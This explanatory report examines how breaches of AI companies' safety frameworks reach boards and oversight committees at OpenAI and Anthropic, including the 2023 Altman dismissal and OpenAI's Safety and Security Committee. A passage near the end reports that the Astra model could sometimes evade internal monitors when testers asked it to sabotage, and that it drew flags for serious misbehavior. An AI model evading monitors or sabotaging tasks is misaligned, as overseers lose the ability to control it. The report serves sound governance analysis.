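# How breaches of AI safety policies reach boards, trusts and safety committees, and what those bodies can stop

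## What counts as departing from a safety policy, and who is supposed to hear of it

Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, publish policies on when a model is too dangerous to train further or release. Such a policy, called a safety framework, names the capabilities the company considers dangerous and the safeguards it must have before it continues training or releases the model. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write one, and four more have joined them since. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists twelve companies that have published one.

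Safety frameworks began as voluntary promises. A 2025 California law, SB 53, now penalizes large developers for breaking their own frameworks, but people inside the company still decide, model by model, whether to follow the framework or set it aside. If they set it aside, what happens next depends on who hears of it and what those people can do. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the people who might hear range from the staff who test a model up to the body that picks the directors.

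### What a framework promises

OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons takes the usual form. The company's main safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), rates a model's capability in this area as "High" if the model can give a novice with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. That help is measured against what the novice could have done with the tools of 2021. OpenAI may not release a model at this level without safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, such as training the model to refuse and monitoring what users ask for. A higher level, "Critical", covers models that could help an expert devise a new threat comparable to the most dangerous known agents. If a model reaches that level, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be enough.

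Checking a promise like this means judging whether the model crossed the line and whether the safeguards were in place, and the wording of many frameworks leaves room for further judgment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve companies' documents against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. The documents use phrases like "may consider" when describing the most consequential steps, including pausing development, and the paper concludes that outsiders have trouble determining whether a company has kept its commitments. The scores cover documents rather than conduct, so a company with a low score may still be careful in practice.

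Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), or RSP, has partly moved away from the if-then form. Earlier versions tied capability thresholds to safeguards that Anthropic would put in place whatever its rivals did. Since a rewrite in February 2026, the policy has presented the more ambitious safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. Many of Anthropic's remaining promises concern procedure, such as publishing a report on its models' risks every three to six months, though it also promises not to weaken its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. When more of a framework consists of procedure, more of its breaches will be procedural, such as a late report or a skipped review.

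### Breaches, exceptions and rewrites

A company can depart from its framework in three ways. The clearest is a breach, in which the company does something the current text forbids or fails to do something the text requires. Breaches can be small. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges, in an October 2024 entry in its log of policy updates, that it finished a round of model evaluations three days after its three-month deadline and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do. Anthropic reported these lapses itself and judged the risk minimal.

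A formal exception is a departure that the framework itself allows. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, and it must judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change, stay more protective than the other developer and share information to back that up. A company that meets all these conditions is following its framework, but the public still gets less protection than the ordinary rule offered, and somebody has to decide that the conditions hold. OpenAI's conditions do not include the board's consent. In a similar case, where a decision to go ahead leans heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose much of the risk anyway, Anthropic's policy requires both the board and the Long-Term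 Benefit Trust (LTBT) to approve the risk report. The LTBT is a body of financially disinterested trustees that elects and removes a majority of Anthropic's directors.

The remaining possibility is that the company changes the text before it acts, so that the act complies. The change can be small, as a footnote in Anthropic's policy shows. The company's ASL-3 security standard, a set of protections against theft of its models, had expressly excluded only one group of insiders, "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On May 14, 2025, Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. A gap that left a model open to theft by a skilled employee could have counted as a breach on May 13 but not a day later. Anthropic's reason, which may well be sound, was that would-be weapons makers were more likely to get at an unguarded model by tricking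 it than by stealing it. The late evaluations of 2024 also led to a rewrite, in which Anthropic lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six to avoid rushed work.

Rewriting a safety policy seldom counts as a breach because everyone measures compliance against the text currently in force. SB 53 fines a company for violating its own framework, and internal channels for reporting noncompliance use the same standard, so an employee who sees a requirement removed has no violation to report. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the LTBT. The directors therefore see the new text, but as a proposed amendment rather than a warning.

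OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a staff group that reviews risk findings and advises management, makes recommendations on changes to the Preparedness Framework, and management decides. OpenAI has a separate document for regulators in California and the European Union, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. Material updates to that document go to a board committee "for oversight", which is weaker than approval, and OpenAI must publish its reasons within 30 days of an update.

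Frequent revisions make a weakened clause harder to spot. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of the RSP since September 2023, five of them from 2026. Some edits tightened the policy, such as one in April 2026 that let the LTBT call for outside review of a risk report. Other companies have loosened their policies without saying why. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, promised in February 2025 to notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain emergencies, but by August promised only that it "may" do so. They acknowledge that such edits can reflect learning, or a change in what a company discloses rather than in what it does. Without a log of reasons, an outsider cannot tell which. Anthropic did explain at length why, in February 2026, it dropped its promise to pause regardless of what its rivals did. That change also narrowed what can count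 as a breach, because the policy now commits Anthropic to delay in only two situations. In one, Anthropic is clearly ahead with a highly capable model and cannot yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. In the other, every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic's own fall short of them.

### The route upward

Two kinds of message travel up through an AI company, not always by the same path. One is the routine file on a model nearing release. At OpenAI, staff test the model and write up its capabilities and safeguards, and the Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do. The chief executive or a designee then makes the final decision, which includes accepting any remaining risk. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, can review that decision and demand reports, and the full board can reverse it.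 The foundation is the nonprofit that appoints the directors of OpenAI Group PBC, the for-profit company that builds and sells the models. Anthropic's route is shorter. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the risk report and send it, with their decision, to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT).

The other kind of message is escalation, in which somebody who suspects a departure reports it upward. Any OpenAI employee can raise a concern about a possible violation, and the company undertakes to investigate, but its Preparedness Framework sets no point at which the board must be told. Anthropic's policy requires that the board get a quarterly update on all reports of noncompliance, and prompt notice if the company finds that a report is substantiated and involves a material safety risk. A report still under investigation can therefore wait for the next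 quarterly update, as can a confirmed breach that managers consider not a material safety risk.

Most other companies describe much less. In the review by Stelling and colleagues, only OpenAI and the South Korean internet company Naver scored above 25% for having a board committee that oversees risk, and only Anthropic had a clearly described oversight body outside its board. Most of the frameworks do not describe the board's role at all.

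At each step someone decides whether to pass the matter on, and directors are badly placed to notice what they aren't told. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, explains that outside directors work part-time and rely on information from executives, who may tell them what they think the board wants to hear. The board can replace the executives, but it depends on them for the information it would need to decide to do so. Schuett proposes internal audit, a team independent of management that reports directly to the board on whether the company's risk controls work. Banks and most listed companies have such a team. Seven of the twelve AI frameworks, including OpenAI's, scored zero on this point.

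### What directors owe, and to whom

Directors owe fiduciary duties to the company and its stockholders, whatever a safety framework may add. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before deciding, and the duty of loyalty forbids them from putting their own interests first. In an ordinary Delaware corporation, these duties tend to favor profit. When directors sell control of the company, the *Revlon* doctrine, named after the case that established it, requires them to seek the best price.

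Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), which are businesses with a stated public purpose. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires a PBC's directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. On July 29, 2026, a Delaware court ruled for the first time on how this duty applies in a change of control. According to the law firm Cooley's summary, *Court holds Revlon duties don't apply to PBC in change-of-control transaction* (2026), the judge held that this duty rules out a test focused on price alone.

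So a PBC board has legal room to hold back a lucrative release for the sake of safety, but it is hard to force a reluctant board to do so. The statute treats directors as having met their duty if their decision was informed and disinterested, and was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The company's public purpose gives the people whom a dangerous model might harm no claim against the directors. Only stockholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue to enforce the balancing requirement. In a listed company, the threshold is 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. At a private company valued at hundreds of billions of dollars, a 2% stake is worth billions.

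### From the right to know to the power to dismiss

That leaves the powers that companies write into their own rules, where "oversight" can mean several different things. The weakest power is a right to information, which the LTBT has when it receives a risk report that the chief executive has already approved. An advisory body can argue for an outcome, but the decision-maker can ignore it. A power to delay holds up an action for a time, or until someone answers an objection. OpenAI expressly denies this power to its Safety Advisory Group, which cannot "filibuster" because management can decide without it. An approval right is stronger again, since the action may not go ahead without the body's consent. Anthropic's board has this right over changes to the RSP, on which the LTBT only gives advice. The power to remove the people who decide is the most drastic, but also the slowest, because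 dismissing a director does not stop a release unless the new directors then act.

A body can hold one of these powers without holding the weaker ones. Suppose a company gives a board committee an absolute veto over the release of any model that crosses its threshold for biological weapons. In March the evaluation team tests a new model and finds it just below the threshold. In April engineers train the model further, and one of them reruns the tests and gets a score just above it. She tells her manager, who thinks the result is noise and wants the tests repeated, but that would take three weeks and the launch is in nine days. Nobody lies, but the file still lists the model as below the threshold, so the veto doesn't apply and the release never reaches the committee's agenda. The committee still has its veto, but its members learn of the April score only from a quarterly summary in July,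 after millions of people have used the model.

Four questions bring out what a body could really have done in a given case:

1. Who must hear of the departure, and how soon?
2. What can the body stop beforehand?
3. What can it reverse afterwards?
4. Who can overrule the body or dismiss its members?

In the first question, the word "must" matters because a committee that may demand any report it likes, as the SSC may, still has to know that there is something to ask about. The second depends on what triggers the power. OpenAI's misuse safeguards for a model with High biological capability apply before external release, so a veto tied to that requirement would not cover the company's internal use of the model. On the third, the value of a reversal depends on what has happened in the meantime. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but as Schuett points out, it cannot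 take back one that it has published for anyone to download. On the fourth, OpenAI's management appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group to one-year terms and chooses its chair, so the people who review a release owe their seats to the executive who decides on it.

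## The GPT-4 test in India and the OpenAI board's removal of Sam Altman, 2022–2023

The earliest documented bypass of a safety review at a leading AI company dates from late 2022, before any developer had published a safety framework. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, reportedly tested OpenAI's unreleased model GPT-4 on users in India without clearance from the two companies' joint review board. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not tell the company's directors. They dismissed him on November 17, 2023, after concluding that they could not trust what he told them. Within five days he had returned, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him were leaving the board.

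Much of the evidence comes from *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a competitor, accused the company of abandoning its charitable mission. The trial took place in spring 2026, and several of the people involved testified under oath about the events of 2022 and 2023. The jury rejected the suit in May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Because the suit concerned OpenAI's turn toward profit, the verdict did not decide whether the directors had been right about Altman.

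### The joint safety board and the test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI set up their joint review in 2021. Microsoft (2023) told the British government that the companies agreed on capability thresholds, and that a joint Deployment Safety Board (DSB) reviewed any model that crossed one before its first release or its use in a further product. Staff prepared files for the DSB on the risks they had found, how they had measured them and what they had done to reduce them, sometimes with outside testers. Microsoft then ran a second review on the finished product. It lists GPT-4 among the models that went through the joint process, but the model could have passed review before its public launch and still have been released earlier in India in a test that nobody had approved.

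The DSB may have been less orderly than this description suggests. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who was then an OpenAI director, testified that its methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge. Microsoft also does not explain what happened if one company skipped the review, or whether anyone had to tell OpenAI's directors.

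On November 23, 2022, during the Indian testing, a user in India complained on Microsoft's public support forum that a chatbot named Sydney had called them "irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was a precursor of the chatbot it added to Bing in February 2023. The complaint doesn't show which model produced the replies. Microsoft told Semafor in 2023 that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020 using "earlier models", but that doesn't establish which model users were talking to two years later.

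The claims that the model was GPT-4 and that the DSB had not approved the test come from later accounts of Altman's dismissal. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal, adds that Altman failed to tell the board. According to Windows Central, Altman had a chance to tell the directors in person but did not mention the test, though OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations. The directors knew by November 2023, because the test was one of the red flags behind the dismissal, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

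On this account, Microsoft skipped the review and OpenAI failed to escalate the matter to its board. Whatever their powers over OpenAI, the directors could not have stopped the test, because they heard about it only afterwards and Microsoft did not answer to them.

### What management told the directors about approvals

Altman did not tell the board about the India test. The directors also complained that he had told them something untrue. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* reports that in the winter of 2022 he told the board that the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. This complaint is arguably more serious, because a director who is told that a review took place has no reason to ask for the records.

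A third dispute concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified under oath that Altman had told her the legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board. Asked whether Altman was telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*).

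Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, described what appears to be the same episode in a 52-page memo to the board in 2023. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from October 2025, shows that he had little first-hand knowledge of it. Every screenshot in that part of the memo came from Murati. Sutskever had not spoken to Jason Kwon, the executive whose opinion Altman had allegedly misreported, and did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB. He had believed at the time that he knew Altman's position on the review, but only second-hand. So there is now sworn evidence that Altman misinformed a senior executive about a safety review, but Sutskever's memo can't establish that the model was released without review.

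Directors had other complaints, unrelated to safety approvals. They were surprised to learn that Altman personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund, though he said he did not benefit from it. Toner also accused Altman of trying to force her off the board. In October 2023 she had co-published a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavorably with Anthropic's. She told a podcast in 2024 that Altman then lied to other directors to turn them against her, Fortune (2024) reported. One alleged lie was that another director, Tasha McCauley, wanted Toner gone. Sutskever, however, testified that he had thought the paper close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director and had at one point supported removing Toner.

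Sutskever's memo was the closest thing the directors had to a written case. He prepared it because the three directors who did not work at OpenAI had asked him for supporting screenshots, and he sent it only to them, as a disappearing email. He kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions about removing him, he would "find a way to make them disappear". The memo called Altman's behavior a "consistent pattern of lying" and suggested people the board might want to interview. Sutskever did not interview them, and he recalled no discussion with the other directors about doing so. In his deposition, he said that secondhand knowledge should be "an invitation for further investigation".

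### Five days in November

OpenAI's board then had six members. Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, the president and board chair, worked at the company. The three outside directors were Toner, the technology entrepreneur McCauley, and Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora. Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but he testified that it wasn't feasible until a majority of directors were "not obviously friendly with Sam". A series of departures from the board produced that majority. The timing of the removal therefore depended at least as much on who sat on the board as on any particular safety incident.

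The four directors who wanted to remove Altman had the legal power to do so. OpenAI's parent was a nonprofit, and a nonprofit has no owners who can outvote its directors. Piedmont Exedra reported that David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert witness for Musk's side, told the jury that selecting and evaluating the chief executive is one of a nonprofit board's most important responsibilities. He also said the board may dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission. The law firm WilmerHale, which later reviewed the dismissal for the new board, found that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion".

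The directors voted on Thursday, November 16, to dismiss Altman and make Murati interim chief executive, and they told Altman the next day. He testified that he was completely shocked and that he warned them that announcing it in a blog post was "a terrible way to execute it". They replied that it was too late to stop (Lopatto, 2026). The only explanation in the post was that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The directors also removed Brockman from the board. He had known nothing of the plan, and he quit the company (Fortune, 2024).

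The board soon lost the executives' support. They told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. By Sutskever's account, Toner answered that it would be consistent. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he did not think these qualified. McCauley testified that she and her colleagues heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Murati, whom the board had just put in charge, began working to bring Altman back. Fortune (2026) quoted a text exchange from the trial in which Altman asked her whether things were going well or badly, and she replied that they were "very bad". The board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch.

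That weekend the directors also held a call with Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would take over the leadership of OpenAI. Sutskever, who opposed the idea, testified that the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all. He did not know which side had made the first approach. The talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised. If Sutskever's recollection is right, the board was still looking for someone to run OpenAI after it had dismissed Altman.

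Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and supplied the computers on which OpenAI developed its models, then gave the staff another place to work. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, openly backed Altman. Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department, as Good Morning America recounted. More than 700 of about 770 OpenAI employees signed a letter threatening to resign and follow Altman there, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), which relayed a Bloomberg report.

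On November 21 the board decided to rehire Altman and Brockman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats in the settlement, while D'Angelo kept his (The Letter Two, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Resumes Board Role Amid New Appointments, Probe Conclusion*, 2024). The three departing directors agreed to leave, without being outvoted or taken to court. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, became chair, and the economist Larry Summers also joined the board.

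### Whether safety was the reason

Toner said the board removed Altman because it could no longer do its job. In her 2024 interview, she said he had an innocuous-sounding explanation for every incident, so the four directors took years to conclude that they could not believe him. Under oath, she described a pattern of behavior rather than a single cause. McCauley similarly testified to "buckets of concerns", including dishonesty, resistance to oversight and complaints from senior managers. She said OpenAI's unusual structure could work only if its leaders kept the board informed.

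On the stand, Altman refused to concede that the board had fired him for lying and attributed the affair to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust, The Mendocino Voice reported.

WilmerHale's findings are close to Altman's wording but also support the old board on several points. A special committee of the new board hired the firm on December 8, 2023. The firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews. In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary but not the full report. According to the summary, the dismissal resulted from a loss of trust and "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security", the pace of development or the company's finances. The firm also found that the old board's public statement had given its reasons accurately. Taylor told reporters that the review found the old board had acted in good faith (OODAloop, 2024).

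The directors said that Altman had misinformed them, including about safety review. They did not say that a particular model was too dangerous to release. A board can lose confidence in its chief executive's reports on safety approvals without believing that any product is unsafe, so WilmerHale's finding on product safety does not prove that the affair had nothing to do with safety. The summary contains no finding on whether Altman told the truth about the three enhancements, the India test or GPT-4 Turbo.

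The summary's other main conclusion is that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". This is a lenient standard, because conduct can justify a dismissal without requiring one. Schizer took a stricter view at the trial, where Musk's lawyer asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. Schizer answered that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. His opinion depends on those assumptions, and Sutskever's deposition shows how uncertain one of them is.

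None of these witnesses is neutral. The committee that hired WilmerHale belonged to a board formed in the deal that brought Altman back, although Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers. Sutskever still had a financial interest in OpenAI when he testified and believed OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. Murati runs a rival company, and Toner and McCauley were defending the decision that led to the loss of their board seats.

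### Empty power or poor preparation

The usual lesson from these five days is that a board's formal power achieves little without the support of staff and funders, and there is good evidence for it. The directors had the authority to remove Altman, but they could not keep him out once Microsoft had offered the staff jobs. Murati said in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly to bring him back. If she was right, the directors could have kept him out only by losing most of the company.

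A competing explanation is that this board lost because it prepared badly. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted on an "abridged timeframe", without warning key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. They had not foreseen that the dismissal would destabilize the company. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. He had not expected employees to feel strongly either way, even though he worked alongside them.

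Murati's role is the best evidence for this second reading. Most or all of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo came from her, and the directors had chosen her to take over from Altman. She shared some of their worries about him, yet she became one of the main people working for his return. Toner testified that Murati had been waiting to see which way the wind would blow, without realizing that she was the wind. The board would have been in a much stronger position with the staff if it had secured Murati's support before the vote.

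The directors had a reason for some of their haste. If Sutskever was right that Altman would have shut the discussions down, a full inquiry, with notice to Microsoft and a hearing for Altman, might have ended before any vote. That risk can't explain why the directors still declined to give employees their reasons once Altman knew. By then they had little left to protect, except perhaps the people who had complained to them, and the reasons might have made some employees hesitate before signing the letter.

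Poor preparation probably explains why the board collapsed so fast. Better preparation may not have changed the result, since Microsoft could have made the same offer to a staff that had heard both sides. The directors did have the legal power to refuse to resign and let the company break up, which is roughly what Toner's answer to the executives implied, but in the end they were not willing to do that.

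Dismissing Altman was also a clumsy remedy for a skipped safety review, since it could not undo the India test. The board's narrower power to reverse management's safety decisions dates from a plan that OpenAI published a month later, in December 2023 (Tong, *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions*). OpenAI announced an anonymous whistleblower hotline in March 2024. It announced the Safety and Security Committee that May, less than ten days after dissolving its team for controlling highly advanced AI (Fortune, 2024). By then most of the directors were new. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until late 2024, testified that she had worried at the time that the replacements lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the people who had left.

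## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and the releases it has delayed

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has formally asked the company to delay a model at least twice, according to sworn testimony in May 2026 by its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter. The models, the dates and the committee's reasons remain secret. The directors who served in 2023 learned of the India test only after it had happened. The SSC gives a few of their successors the job of reviewing models before release.

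### From Altman's committee to Kolter's

The SSC had no power to stop anything when the board created it on May 28, 2024. Its task was to make recommendations to the full board, starting with a 90-day review of the company's safety processes (OpenAI, 2024). Six of its nine members worked at OpenAI: Altman and five senior staff, including the heads of preparedness, safety systems and security. The other three were Taylor, who chaired the committee, D'Angelo, and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Altman was therefore helping to oversee his own decisions as chief executive.

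Two more outside directors joined that summer. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command, joined in June, and Kolter joined in August. Kolter heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, and OpenAI cited his research on the safety and robustness of AI models. The Bradford Era's *CMU director Zico Kolter joins OpenAI board focused on safety* (2024) described him as the board's only AI researcher and said his appointment countered criticism that insiders dominated the committee.

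On September 16, 2024, OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that the committee would become an independent board committee, with Kolter as chair and D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as the other members. Altman, Taylor and the staff members were no longer on it. Of the four remaining members, only D'Angelo had been a director in 2023, when he voted to remove Altman. Company leaders would brief the committee on the safety evaluations of major releases. The committee would also, "along with the full board", oversee launches, with "the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are addressed". It had already reviewed the safety assessment of o1, a model OpenAI was launching that month.

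The phrase "along with the full board" leaves it unclear whether the SSC could delay a release by itself. In February 2025, OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* omitted the phrase and described the authority as the committee's own. The revised Preparedness Framework, published two months later, did not mention a power to delay. The committee probably kept the power, since a board can grant one without writing it into a safety framework. In autumn 2025, the attorney general conditions put the committee's powers into an agreement with two states, and Kolter said that November that the conditions largely confirmed what the committee could already do. But an employee who read only the framework would not have known that the committee could delay a release.

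In September 2024, OpenAI also promised to build an "integrated safety and security framework" that the Safety and Security Committee would approve. The Preparedness Framework of April 2025 contains no record of such approval and leaves later amendments to management.

### How a release decision travels

The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release and any AI agent that substantially advances what such systems can do, even if only OpenAI's staff will use it. OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with a preset score that would suggest the model has reached High or Critical capability. Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which can find that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or ask for a deeper study, such as laboratory trials or attempts by experts to misuse the model. The group is supposed to weigh all the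 available evidence, so a high score alone does not determine its finding.

If the model has crossed a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report. It sets out how the model could cause severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also describes the protections against each danger, how well they work and what risk remains. The advisory group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose others. Under the framework, the group should keep its demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

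The framework's first version, from December 2023, set a firmer limit by allowing OpenAI to release only models that scored "medium" or below for risk after safeguards. The 2025 version replaced that score with a judgment on whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI called the old method flawed because it involved rerunning capability tests on the model with its safeguards in place. That may be a fair criticism, but a committee of outsiders can check a score more easily than a judgment.

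Because management can overrule the advisory group, it is hard to say when overruling it departs from the framework. One passage requires a model with High capability to have sufficient safeguards before release and makes the group responsible for assessing them. Another gives management "all final decisions, including accepting any residual risks". If the group found the safeguards inadequate and Altman released the model anyway, an employee could report a breach of the first passage, and Altman could reply that the second allowed the release.

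The SSC might not learn that management has overruled the advisory group. OpenAI must document the group's decision and reasoning, but the framework does not require anyone to send that record to the committee or tell it that the group was overruled. The framework entitles the committee to "visibility into processes" and any reports it demands, and the board can reverse a decision and "mandate a revised course of action". Employees may request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information, so an engineer could learn of a disagreement before any director did. A briefing on a major release ought to mention the dispute, but the managers who had overruled the group would give that briefing. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee* (2025), a paper that compares what the framework permits with what it claims, concludes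 that reducing AI risk requires stronger governance than the industry's self-regulation.

### Two formal requests

For more than a year after the reorganization, outsiders had no evidence that the committee had ever used its power. Kolter said the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met" (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). He declined to say whether it had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings were confidential.

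Kolter said more when he testified in *Musk v. Altman*. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by lawyers and advocates who have criticized OpenAI's restructuring, quotes the transcript. He said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". It had also asked for information before its final review "many other times", and these requests had ended up delaying the model too. He said the committee had met no pushback.

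Kolter's testimony is much better evidence than a company announcement because he was under oath and critics of OpenAI accept his account. His mention of a "final review" also suggests that the committee examines at least some models before release, which the framework does not require. The delays caused by the committee's questions may matter more than the two formal requests, because the committee can ask for missing data without showing that a model is dangerous, and a manager would find it awkward to refuse. But questions delay a release only if management waits for the committee to finish its review.

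Kolter spoke of requesting delays in both 2025 and 2026, although OpenAI had announced that the committee could impose them. He may simply have been polite, since a request from a committee that can insist works much like an order. But if management has never refused a request, nobody outside the company knows what would happen if it did. Management may have agreed because it accepts that the committee has the last word, or because the committee asked only for delays that did the company little harm. Kolter's description would fit both a three-day wait for a test result and a three-month delay while a competitor launches.

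Kolter has said that the committee's work extends to the effects of chatbots on mental health, so the two requests may have had nothing to do with the dangers that the Preparedness Framework covers. He did not say in his testimony how many releases the committee had reviewed, so it is hard to tell whether two is a lot. Not For Private Gain counts the delays as evidence that OpenAI is complying with the attorney general conditions of October 2025, which goes a little too far because the delays could have happened before then.

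### Astra and the overdue rewrite

Kolter testified four months before OpenAI released its first model with Critical capability. The framework did not specify the safeguards such a model would need, and OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before a model reached that level.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI determined that a model called Astra might have Critical capability in cybersecurity. Eleven days later, the company announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI also promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this change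 as a rewrite already in progress.

According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI restarted its largest training run on August 28. The company confirmed the Critical rating on September 1, in its *Path to Astra* (2026), and released the model two days later, while the framework still had its April 2025 text. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's safeguards from training through release, but OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of the framework by early December.

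The older framework also doesn't make clear which board can reverse a decision. It gives that power to "the Board", but it predates the recapitalization, after which the nonprofit and the OpenAI PBC each had a board. The same people hold most of the seats on both, so the ambiguity may matter only if the boards disagree. OpenAI still called this framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks in a May 2026 post introducing its separate framework for regulators (OpenAI, 2026).

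Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI improvised safeguards for Astra instead of drawing them from standards written in advance. OpenAI did take substantial precautions, including stricter isolation during development and a required alignment test before internal use. But because of the late rewrite, the SSC had no published standard for Critical safeguards against which to check management's work.

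OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was better aligned than its predecessor, with about half as many flags for serious misbehavior in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. It also reported that Astra could sometimes evade internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. Someone had to decide that the remaining risk was acceptable for release, but neither the overview nor the August post mentioned the committee or the Safety Advisory Group. The committee may have reviewed the release, or even prompted the pauses, but OpenAI presented the pauses as the company's own decisions.

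### Part-time directors and management's briefings

To judge a release like Astra's, the SSC has to understand long technical reports and notice what they omit. Its members do this part-time, alongside other jobs. Kolter works at Carnegie Mellon and D'Angelo at Quora, which is a major OpenAI customer through its chatbot platform, Poe.

Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help the committee. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires only in early 2026, mostly for grantmaking and general operations, and still had no chief executive by September. When asked at the trial whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, Taylor indicated that it did not, and described it as a "grantmaking organization" and the OpenAI PBC as the part that "ensures safety". The critics take this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders undervalue the nonprofit's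 oversight role. However, the question was about research, and a committee can oversee safety work without doing research itself.

The committee would still need people to prepare its reviews. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, told O'Brien in 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic" about the committee, particularly if it could hire staff. Ten months later he co-wrote the *Not For Private Gain* report. The committee may have help that OpenAI has not announced, since the attorney general conditions oblige the OpenAI PBC to lend the nonprofit personnel. Borrowed staff could read the evaluation files and check that the tests covered the version about to be released. But they would be reviewing their own employer and might hesitate to report problems to the committee.

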